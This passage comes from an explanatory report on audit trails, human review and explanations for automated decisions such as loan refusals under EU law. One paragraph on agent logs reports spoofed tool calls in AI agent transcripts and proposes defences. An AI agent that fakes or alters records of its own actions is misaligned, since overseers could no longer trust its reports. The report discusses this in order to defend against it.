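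| Mon 09:15 | *Score and threshold.* Score 512, cut-off 560, refusal sent | Did the fault change the result? | Nobody can tell a narrow refusal from a hopeless application |
| Mon 10:30 | *Drift alert.* PSI of 0.31 against a limit of 0.1, sent to the data team, first opened Wed 11:52 | When could the bank have known? | The bank can say that it learned of the fault on Wednesday |
| Wed 11:20 | *What the reviewer saw.* The second applicant's score, the reason "income too low", the salary field and a payslip, which the officer opened | Did the officer have the facts needed to judge? | A well-founded override looks the same as a guess |
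| Wed 11:31 | *Override.* Officer 27 changes "refuse" to "grant" because the payslip shows a regular salary | Who departed from the system, and why? | Nobody can see that the reason also applies to other applicants |
| Wed 11:58 | *Suspension.* The head of lending stops automated refusals; the last one leaves at 12:03; staff receive the pending cases | Who stopped the system, and how quickly did it stop? | Refusals sent after the order go unnoticed |
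| Thu 15:00 | *Reversal.* The search criteria, the 214 refusals found, and the first applicant's new score of 611; the original refusal stays in the file | Did the bank find everyone, and did it decide each case again? | An auditor cannot repeat the search or see whom it missed |
| Thu 16:10 | *Notices.* A letter to the applicant and a correction to the credit agency, with proof of delivery | Who knows about the correction? | Others may keep relying on the refusal |

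The PSI in the fourth row is the drift measure described in the previous section. A model version label such as "4.2" is of little use if the bank has since overwritten the files. Buscemi and colleagues look for version records that let engineers reproduce an earlier state of the system, and for the history of the data behind it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, suggests giving each training run its own identifier so that engineers can trace a faulty output back to the data used to train the model.

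Linking the entries is as important as making them. The first applicant's case number belongs on her entries and on the reversal, and an incident number belongs on every entry about the failed feed. Without the incident number, her file shows a refusal on Monday and a loan on Thursday without explaining the change, and an auditor might suspect that she got the loan through a contact at the bank.

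With the links, an investigator can break the delay into stages. The alert went unopened for 49 hours and 22 minutes. The head of lending then took six minutes to order the halt, and the system took another five to stop. Having someone read the bank's alerts promptly would therefore shorten the delay more than a faster stop button would. Knight Capital's published record lacked the times needed for this calculation.

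The same times bear on what the bank owes each applicant. The bank sent the first applicant's refusal 75 minutes before the alert, so even a perfect response to the alert would not have protected her, but it would have protected anyone the bank refused on Tuesday. A court deciding whether the bank was careless might treat her differently from the Tuesday applicants.

Logging under Article 12 would reliably produce only the first four entries, and the fourth could be incomplete because the time someone opened the alert may exist only in an email system. The bank has to design the other five itself. It also needs an entry for the restart, with the name of the person who approved it and the evidence that the feed was working again.

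### How a hash chain exposes later changes

An audit trail is of little use against the organisation that keeps it if that organisation can secretly edit it. After a scandal, a manager at the bank might want to delete the alert or change the record of when someone opened it. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable.

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a hash. In a chain, the system calculates the hash for each new entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

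h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Suppose the manager changes entry 4, the alert. Its recalculated hash no longer matches the stored h_4. If the manager also replaces the stored h_4, the stored h_5 no longer matches, because the system calculated it from the old h_4. The mismatch passes down the chain to the last entry.

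A manager who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 4 onwards in a fraction of a second. The chain protects the trail only if someone outside the bank holds a copy of a later hash. If the bank sent its latest hash to its auditor every hour, the manager would have to alter the auditor's copy too to hide a change. Changes to entries made since the last copy could still go undetected, so the interval should be shorter where people have more reason to alter the log. The outside copy also exposes a manager who cuts off the end of the log, which the chain alone would not reveal because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

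A valid chain does not show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the feed wrongly reported a salary of zero, the chain preserves the error. The chain also does not show that the log is complete, because an unrecorded event leaves no gap. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, make the same point about digital signatures, which they propose for the records of AI agents that write software. A valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has edited it since. It does not show that the record is true or includes every relevant fact, and it does not prevent someone from deleting the whole record.

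Agents make the problem harder because they may be able to write to their own logs. Kainan and Hershman cite a review of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI that found spoofed tool calls (faked requests to other software) in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. They recommend storing logs where the agent cannot reach them, and suggest withholding an agent's work if its record is missing, so that the agent gains nothing by deleting the record.

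To find omissions, an auditor has to compare the log with a source that the people who keep the log do not control. If the company that prints the bank's letters posted 1,312 refusals in a week and the log contains 1,309, three refusals are missing from the log.

### The Post Office and Horizon

A false entry under the wrong name can do more harm than a missing one, as the UK Post Office's Horizon system showed. Fujitsu supplied this accounting software to branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches under contract, generally had to cover any shortfall it reported. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in prosecutions linked to Horizon, many for theft or false accounting.

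In December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could make branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. The judge also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the older version of Horizon, a transaction that Fujitsu staff inserted could appear under the branch's own identity. For several years up to 2015, the logs for the most powerful support accounts recorded when staff logged on and off but not what they changed.

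Bugs probably explain more of the false shortfalls than remote changes do. But a sub-postmaster charged with theft could not rule out either, because the records that might have settled the question were incomplete and Fujitsu held them. English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise, so gaps in the records worked against the accused. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute, an unusual step.

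Tamper evidence would not have solved this problem. Fujitsu used digital seals to detect later changes to its archive of transactions, and its staff described the seals in evidence for prosecutions. If an engineer inserted a transaction under a branch's identity, the seals could not reveal the false attribution, because it was already in the record when the record was sealed.

Our bank runs the same risk whenever an engineer corrects data directly in the database. The system should record the change under the engineer's own identity, along with the old value and the reason, and the engineer should not be able to turn off this logging. The FDA's Part 11 already required such a record in 1997. The person whose file was changed should also be able to obtain the entry, since sub-postmasters could not challenge changes they could not see.

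### When a complete log cannot answer the question

Even a complete and accurate log may not establish the fact a court needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) sets out a test for when a record can establish such a fact. The test covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a secure environment or whether a person could have intervened. It does not cover questions about patterns, such as whether a system is fair.

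In Janssen's terms, a record answers a question only if some procedure could work out the correct answer from its contents. Suppose an officer has authority to block a refusal on one day, and nobody has that authority on another. If the system writes identical entries on both days, any procedure must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

Janssen concludes that a record must label events in terms that match the legal category, for instance by marking a file as health data and not just as "file 88". It must also contain the relationship on which the answer to the legal question depends. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI agent reads confidential documents about a company deal, and a second agent sends a message to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted. The legal question is whether information from the documents reached the message, and a list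 of permitted actions cannot show this.

The loan trail above fails this test for the first applicant. It shows that the system calculated her refusal at 09:14 and sent it at 09:15, but not whether anyone could have known about it in that minute or had the authority to hold it. The trail does better for the second applicant because an officer intervened. But if the officer had let that refusal through, the trail would not show whether she had permission to stop it or how many other files she had to check that hour, which matters because 300 refusals would have left her 12 seconds for each.

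The bank should also record who had authority to override at each moment, how long each refusal was pending before it went out, and how many cases were in the reviewer's queue. These facts change less often than scores do, so the extra storage would be small.

The argument is close to a truism, since a record cannot prove a fact it leaves out. Janssen accepts that it would be trivial if companies' records already had both features, and has designed an experiment in which three expert panels would try to answer the same questions from different kinds of record. The 2026 report gives no results. A court can also combine a log with staff rosters, access lists and witnesses, so a gap in the log does not necessarily defeat a case, but memories fade and companies overwrite access lists. The test is useful in practice because it makes designers start with the questions someone may ask later, whereas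 most logs are designed around what the software can easily record.

The test also sets only a minimum. As Janssen says, a record with the right labels and links can still be false or selective. He doubts that more logging of the same kind would help much, because extra entries that omit the officer's authority would still leave it unrecorded.

### Retention, data protection and the reviewers' own privacy

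A trail detailed enough to answer all these questions would contain a lot of personal data. The loan file includes salaries, payslips and perhaps medical costs, and the GDPR requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. Buscemi and colleagues therefore check for deletion policies as well as logs. The duties to keep records and to delete them conflict most for refused applicants, who have no continuing relationship with the bank but are the most likely to need the evidence.

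The bank can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the trail for different periods. It might keep the full input until the time for complaints and claims has passed, then delete the payslips and keep only the score, the version, the outcome and the reason code. If the logs show a fault, the bank should pause deletion for everyone the fault may have affected, including those who have not complained. The ISO draft supports using different retention periods. It reserves long-term storage for logs that law or regulation requires, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by VDE, the German electrical engineering association.

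Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks every later link, so the usual solution is to store the personal data outside the chain and put only its hash in the entry. The bank can then delete the data while the chain stays valid. Hashing the data alone is not enough, because a monthly salary in whole euros below 20,000 has only 20,000 possible values, and a computer could hash them all almost instantly and find the match. The system should join a long random number to the salary before hashing it, store that number with the data, and delete both together.

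The trail also monitors the bank's own staff. It can show which documents an officer opened, how long she spent on each and how often she disagreed with the system. These records are useful evidence that she did a proper review, but they also document her working day in detail. In Germany, a works council normally has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

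Monitoring can also distort the evidence. If officers know that the bank measures reading time, some will leave files open while they do something else. If managers question every override but never an approval, officers will learn to approve. A bank that ranks staff by their override rates will change the behaviour it is trying to measure. The next section examines what those rates can reveal about reviewers.

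It is better to log a code for each officer and keep the list of names separately, with access only for a stated reason such as a complaint, an audit or a suspected fault, than to remove reviewers' names altogether. Without the names, the bank could not find the other cases of an officer who had made serious mistakes. The bank should also log each use of the list, so that officers can find out who has looked at their work.

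## Whether people with override powers correct errors

People who have the power to override an automated system may not use it, or may use it in the wrong cases. Public bodies in Poland and Spain let staff override computer classifications that affected people's job prospects and safety, but the staff seldom did.

### Poland's job-seekers and Spain's VioGén

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined what help they could get, and people in the third could get very little. Advisors had the authority to change a category. In 2015 the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon reported that advisors had done so in 0.58% of cases.

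The TechDispatch report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes working conditions that help explain this figure. Advisors had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. The way the system presented its results made it hard to judge whether they suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Agreeing with the algorithm took no effort and carried no risk, so the formal power to disagree had little practical value.

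Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer answers a questionnaire, and the system assigns a risk level that determines how closely the police protect her. Officers can raise the level, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), a 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that they followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about whether officers judge for themselves.

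### What an override rate can show

If VioGén assigned the right level in 95% of cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time. So would an officer who changed one level in 20 at random without reading any files. Either could have produced the Spanish agreement rate, so nobody can interpret it without knowing how often the system was wrong.

An override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors reviewers corrected, because they cannot correct a decision without changing it. If the Polish algorithm put 5% of people in the wrong category, it made 500 errors in every 10,000 classifications. Advisors changed about 58 in 10,000, so they would have corrected fewer than 12% of the errors even if every change was right. They could have corrected more than half only if the algorithm was wrong in about 1% of cases, which is implausible for a system that predicts people's prospects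 of finding work. The Polish figure is therefore stronger evidence of weak review than the Spanish one.

Two reviewers can override decisions at the same rate but differ greatly in how many errors they correct. Suppose a bank's system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewer A catches 30% of the wrong decisions (150) and mistakenly changes 1% of the correct ones (95), making 245 changes in total. Reviewer B also changes 245 decisions but picks them at random, and would be expected to catch only about 12 of the wrong ones.

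| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 150 | 12 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 95 | 233 |
| Total overrides | 245 | 245 |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 445 | 721 |
| Accuracy afterwards | 95.6% | 92.8% |

A and B have the same override rate, 2.45%, so a manager who looked only at that rate would not see that A raises the bank's accuracy above the system's original 95% while B lowers it.

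Review improves accuracy only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils:

c × p > f × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. When 5% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one to correct more decisions than they spoil. Reviewer A is 30 times as likely. If the software company improves the system until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, the required ratio rises to 99, and A, with the same skill, corrects only 30 decisions for every 99 spoiled. A bank that upgrades its system should therefore test its reviewers again.

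Accuracy also weights all errors equally. If refusing an applicant who would have repaid does more harm than lending to someone who defaults, a reviewer who mostly changes refusals to approvals may be worth having even if total accuracy falls slightly.

### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that lawmakers rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified part of the reason in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly.

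Green's more distinctive claim is that the policies themselves do harm. An agency that could not otherwise defend an unreliable algorithm can adopt it by promising that an official will check the results. If the official then misses an error, the agency can blame the official instead of the people who chose the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the system's reputation as the front of a car protects its driver.

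The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many oncologists did not have the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could use the algorithm. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, and thinks lawmakers should ban systems that violate fundamental rights instead of relying on reviewers to fix the results.

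Defenders of oversight can point to places where it has worked. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A software fault sometimes made the system display the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the Polish advisors, they had useful information of their own, including what the caller had told them.

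The disagreement depends largely on what an agency would do if it could not rely on human review. If it would abandon a bad algorithm, a rule that lets it keep the algorithm by adding a reviewer does harm, even if the reviewer catches some errors. If it would use the algorithm anyway, a reviewer like A is better than none. Green's critique is therefore strongest against rules that treat review as a reason to allow a system. It is weaker against Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which adds human oversight to separate requirements for accuracy and testing. Even then, a provider may be tempted to test less carefully because someone will check the output.

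Johann Laux has proposed building suspicion of reviewers into the rules, which he calls "institutionalised distrust". According to the EDPS, organisations would have to justify their use of a system, limit or rotate overseers' terms, involve several people in decisions, and publish the results of oversight tests. People could also challenge the oversight in court. The EDPS warns that this may fail if an organisation's norms are biased. Staff who processed Robodebt notices, for instance, worked under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

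### What experiments have found

In a 1999 study of automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit. Students with an automated aid responded to 59% of the events the aid failed to report, while students without one responded to 97% of the same events. In a later experiment that Barot describes, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score did worse than the algorithm alone, could not tell how well they or the algorithm had done, and amplified its bias against certain groups.

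Expertise reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from AI. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

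Another medical experiment from 2023 shows why the harm from automation bias should be weighed against the system's benefits. Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to look for torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician worked both with and without AI, a crossover design that let the researchers compare people with themselves. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI, but their accuracy also rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. At those rates, they would make 36 errors in 1,000 diagnoses with AI instead of 128 without it, and automation bias would account for about 16 of the 36. This comparison does not show how many of the AI's own mistakes the clinicians corrected.

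More recent experiments have tested decisions closer to those the AI Act covers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that feature, and some decided without AI. The researchers then held interviews and workshops. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether those interests were stated or implicit.

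This result supports Green, because it suggests that replacing an unfair system does more good than asking people to supervise it. In the experiment, decisions made with the fairer system showed less gender bias, though the participants' own biases still affected those decisions. The reviewers' task was also close to impossible because, as with the drug manufacturer's fault grades, a bias of this kind is hard to see one case at a time. An employer that relies on recruiters to prevent discrimination therefore needs to show them the overall pattern or give that job to someone else.

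*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, University of Washington, 2025) reports an extreme case of this pattern. In the experiment, 528 people chose between job applicants using simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured a particular racial group. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose applicants from different groups at equal rates. With biased AI, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. When participants took a test of unconscious associations beforehand, selections that went against racial stereotypes rose by 13%. Real recruiters, unlike the participants, bear the consequences of a bad hire and might be more careful, but the Commission's experiment used professionals and gives little reason to expect this.

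Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. The trial was small, and the advice was wrong unusually often, which should have made its errors easier to suspect than those of a system that is nearly always right.

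The radiologists and doctors in these experiments rejected some of the bad advice, so the results do not show that override powers are useless. They show that an organisation cannot assume its reviewers resemble A, and that reviewers' qualifications, training and authority are poor substitutes for measuring what they catch.

### How to tell the two reviewers apart

Four methods could help our bank distinguish A from B, and each has a different weakness.

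The most direct test is to use *seeded errors*. The bank could create 40 fictitious applicants whom the system wrongly refuses, and mix them into each reviewer's cases. Reviewer A should catch about 12 and reviewer B about one. Airports do something similar with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one, so the software trains them as well as testing them.

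Forty planted errors are enough to separate reviewer A from reviewer B but not to rank good reviewers, because chance alone could move A's score anywhere between about 6 and 18. The bank also needs to check the decisions that each reviewer changed, since someone who overturned every refusal would catch all 40 errors. Planted errors test only for faults that somebody thought of, and they can make reviewers more alert than usual. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A bank that plants too many errors will therefore overestimate how many real ones its reviewers find.

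The second method is an *independent second review*. The EDPS distinguishes between a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision and two reviewers who work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. Parallel review lets the bank estimate the total number of errors, including those both reviewers missed. Suppose a second reviewer finds 100 real errors in the same 10,000 decisions, and A had also found 30 of them. A caught 30% of the second reviewer's errors, so the best estimate is that A caught 30% of all errors. Since A found 150, the total is about 500 (150 ÷ 0.3). Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

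The estimate assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If both notice the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, their lists will overlap more. With an overlap of 60, the bank would estimate only 250 errors, half the true number. Someone also has to decide which decisions on the two lists were wrong.

A third option is to have reviewers *record a judgement before they see the output*. Barot describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. People had written all of it. Bad advice worsened the doctors' diagnoses under either label. Barot suggests that they may have followed it because they had no chance to form a view first, rather than because they deferred to the machine. Recording officers' first views, as suggested earlier for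 automation bias, would also show whether they changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the score, or wrong answers to right ones. B's first views would be unrelated to the facts of the cases. The EDPS recommends this method only for non-urgent tasks.

Finally, the bank can *follow up outcomes*. If officers overturn refusals, it will eventually learn whether those applicants repaid. To learn whether applicants whose refusals the officers upheld would have repaid, it would have to lend to a small random sample of them and accept some losses.

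Nobody could run that experiment with police protection. Outcomes are also harder to interpret there, because protection changes them. If police guard a woman rated at high risk and her former partner does not attack her, the rating may have been right or wrong. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review had examined the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed, and that the system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Each of those deaths warrants an investigation into what the officer knew and could have changed. But calculating an error rate also requires the number of women at each risk level, because even a small risk leads to some deaths when very many women face it.

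### What a 10% sample misses

A bank that makes thousands of decisions a day cannot apply these methods to all of them, so it may have auditors check a sample. Suppose 20 of its 10,000 decisions contain a serious fault and auditors check 10% at random. Each faulty decision has a 90% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all 20 escape is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

About one time in eight, the auditors would find nothing wrong. To reduce that chance to 1%, they would have to check about 21% of the decisions.

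This calculation assumes that auditors recognise every fault they see. If they catch only 30%, as Reviewer A does, each faulty decision has a 3% chance of being found, and the chance of missing all 20 rises to 54%. An audit that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that the decisions were sound, unless the bank has tested its auditors.

Auditors can find more faults with less work if they choose their sample well. If all 20 faults are among 200 applications with missing salary data, checking those 200 instead of 1,000 at random puts all of them in front of a reviewer. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and including different groups of people in the sample. The bank should keep some random checks, because it can target only the faults it already suspects.

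The EDPS also points out that auditors usually sample decisions after they have taken effect, and that sampling may not help people whose cases are not picked. If auditors find a fault, the bank still needs to search for everyone the fault affected, as it did after the salary feed failed.

### The Supervisor's analysis and checklist

The EDPS's 2025 analysis groups common mistakes about oversight into wrong assumptions about the technology, how people behave, and how people and technology interact. Following work by Sterz and colleagues, it sets four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning they try to reduce risks to the people affected. A reviewer can meet the first three conditions and still put the employer's interests first, as many did in the Commission's experiment.

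In May 2026 the EDPS turned the analysis into a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It covers both staff who use a system's recommendations and operators who supervise a system and can intervene. Many items address the problems that Polish advisors had. Under the checklist, the operator's task description should explicitly mention the option to override. Operators should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they review. They should also be able to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisals, if they suspect a wider fault.

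The checklist includes most of the methods that would separate A from B. It calls for regularly injecting simulated anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. More than one person should independently oversee decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on individuals, and the organisation should document how often operators disagree. Auditors should check a defined share of decision logs, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. The checklist gives 10% as an example, though the arithmetic above shows that checking 10% is no guarantee.

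Periodically testing how operators decide without the system could also detect a loss of skill that override rates would not reveal. A reviewer who is losing the ability to do the task unaided will also find it harder to spot the machine's mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI, before and after the centres introduced it for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the drop.

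The checklist suggests two measures of oversight, the error detection rate and override frequency. Only the detection rate separates A from B. The EDPS also says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in production, which is a reason not to reward a high override frequency. The checklist sets no minimum detection rate, and the EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal compliance assessment. An institution could tick the box for measuring error detection after finding that its reviewers miss 90% of errors. A stricter checklist would require the institution to set a minimum rate in advance, and to suspend the system or redesign the review if reviewers fell below it.

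### Doubts among financial supervisors

Financial regulators began to question human review more openly in 2026, mainly because of AI agents. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability mattered more than having a person in the loop.

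Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further the following month. In *Agents of change*, a speech mainly about cyber risk, trading and payments, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a person to approve everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be necessary. Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) described this as a potential shift, after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

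Members of a consortium that advises the Bank and the FCA had raised similar concerns. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that in February one member predicted that errors would become harder to detect as firms used more AI, and that firms might have to monitor a system's individual components in real time instead of its outputs. At the June meeting, according to the Bank, members observed that firms widely rely on a human in the loop, although this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more wargaming, in which people simulate a crisis to see how a system responds to unexpected data. The minutes record members' opinions, not Bank policy.

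These doubts do not apply directly to a loan officer who reviews 40 refusals a day. Breeden was talking about agents that may take many actions too quickly for anyone to read them all, whereas a bank can limit the number of refusals each officer reviews. If the bank gives officers more cases than they can read, it will have the same problem. A wargame also would not help an applicant whom the system has already refused by mistake.

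The FSB took a less sweeping position in a consultation report in June and, according to the Bank of Japan, published the final version in October. In the June draft, the FSB distinguishes "nominal" oversight from meaningful oversight, in which people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It expects financial firms to reward the quality of reviewers' decisions and to analyse the pattern of overrides. For AI agents, it says firms should investigate reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations, as well as overrides that suggest a widespread fault in the agent. This is a sensible use of override rates, because an unusual rate leads firms to examine the cases rather than assume the reviewer is at fault.

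The FSB also accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, while people and firms remain accountable. An automated monitor does not get tired and can read every decision, but it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks if both use the same model or data. Firms can test it with seeded errors, as they would test a person, and can use many more of them. Accountability is harder to test. A senior manager who is accountable for wrong refusals has a reason to find out how many the bank's reviewers miss, but that reason is weak if supervisors ask who is in charge but don't ask for the detection rate.

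## Explanations for the reviewer, the affected person and the auditor

A bank whose reviewers miss most seeded errors could try showing them why the system produced each output, but in some experiments explanations made people more likely to accept wrong outputs. Applicants and auditors also need explanations, for different purposes.

### One refusal, three readers

Suppose our bank's scoring system adds up points for each fact about an applicant, including 3 points for every €100 of monthly salary. The woman with the steady job earns €3,300 a month, which is worth 99 points. Without those points, instead of 611 she scored 512, below the cut-off of 560.

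The reason the bank gave her, "income too low for the amount requested", does not mention the zero. She, the reviewer and the auditor each need a more specific explanation of the refusal.

| Reader | What they have to decide | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An officer, before the refusal goes out | Whether to hold it | A warning beside the salary field, "€0, no answer from salary feed", with a link to the payslip |
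| The applicant, after the refusal | Whether to challenge it, and with what evidence | "We used a monthly salary of €0. With €1,600 or more, we would have approved the loan." |
| An auditor, perhaps two years later | Whether the bank's account is true, and whom else the fault affected | The model, the lending rules and the exact inputs, so that the auditor can rerun the case |

The applicant can compare the €0 with her payslip and see the mistake at once, but she could not learn from the officer's warning whether the missing salary changed the result. The auditor's job is to check statements such as the bank's figure of €1,600, so the auditor cannot accept that figure unchecked. An officer with two minutes per file would not have time to use a copy of the model.

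Telling some readers less can also be justified. If a bank told every applicant exactly what triggers its fraud checks, fraudsters would learn to avoid them. But giving the affected person less detail can put them at a disadvantage. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), describes online hiring tests that show employers more detailed results than they show candidates. Candidates can hardly defend themselves against results they have not seen, and the AP considers this hard to reconcile with their right to an explanation.

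### What providers must tell the reviewer

The European Commission's *Article 13*, the AI Act's rule on information for deployers, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce it and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe any technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs.

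Article 13 mostly requires information about the system in general. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output only "where applicable", so it does not clearly require a reason for each score. Article 14 has a similar limit. In the European Commission's text, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A provider could therefore argue that a clear manual is enough. That argument is weaker for a complicated model, because an officer may be unable to use a score of 512 appropriately without knowing what lowered it.

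A manual can still contain the most useful fact. If the software company knows that scores are unreliable when the salary is missing, it should tell the bank, which should show the warning on the officer's screen. A provider that builds on another company's model may lack such information. Punzi and colleagues warn that in recruitment this gap can also make it harder for the employer to oversee the system, which ultimately affects applicants. Article 13 starts to apply on the same dates as Article 14.

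Reviewers may also have to give their own reasons for a decision. Respondents to the AP's consultation on human intervention thought it could be important to consider how far a reviewer must be able to justify a decision, according to the *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). For example, a loan officer who has to explain a refusal needs to give more than a score.

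### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what that phrase means.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough information, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already met its obligations.

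CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna court hearing her case appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's account.

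In February 2025 the EU court confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, because they cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, since neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot refuse to explain a system on the grounds that it is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the claimant how far different data would have led to a different result. If the real assessment differed from the one disclosed to her, the company must explain that difference too.

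Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list.

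In effect, the ruling gives the affected person a short account and lets an authority check the evidence behind it. This is sensible because a list of other people's scores would mean little to most applicants. But it depends on an authority being willing to check, and the ruling came more than five years after CK first won in an Austrian court.

### Article 86 and decisions that people make

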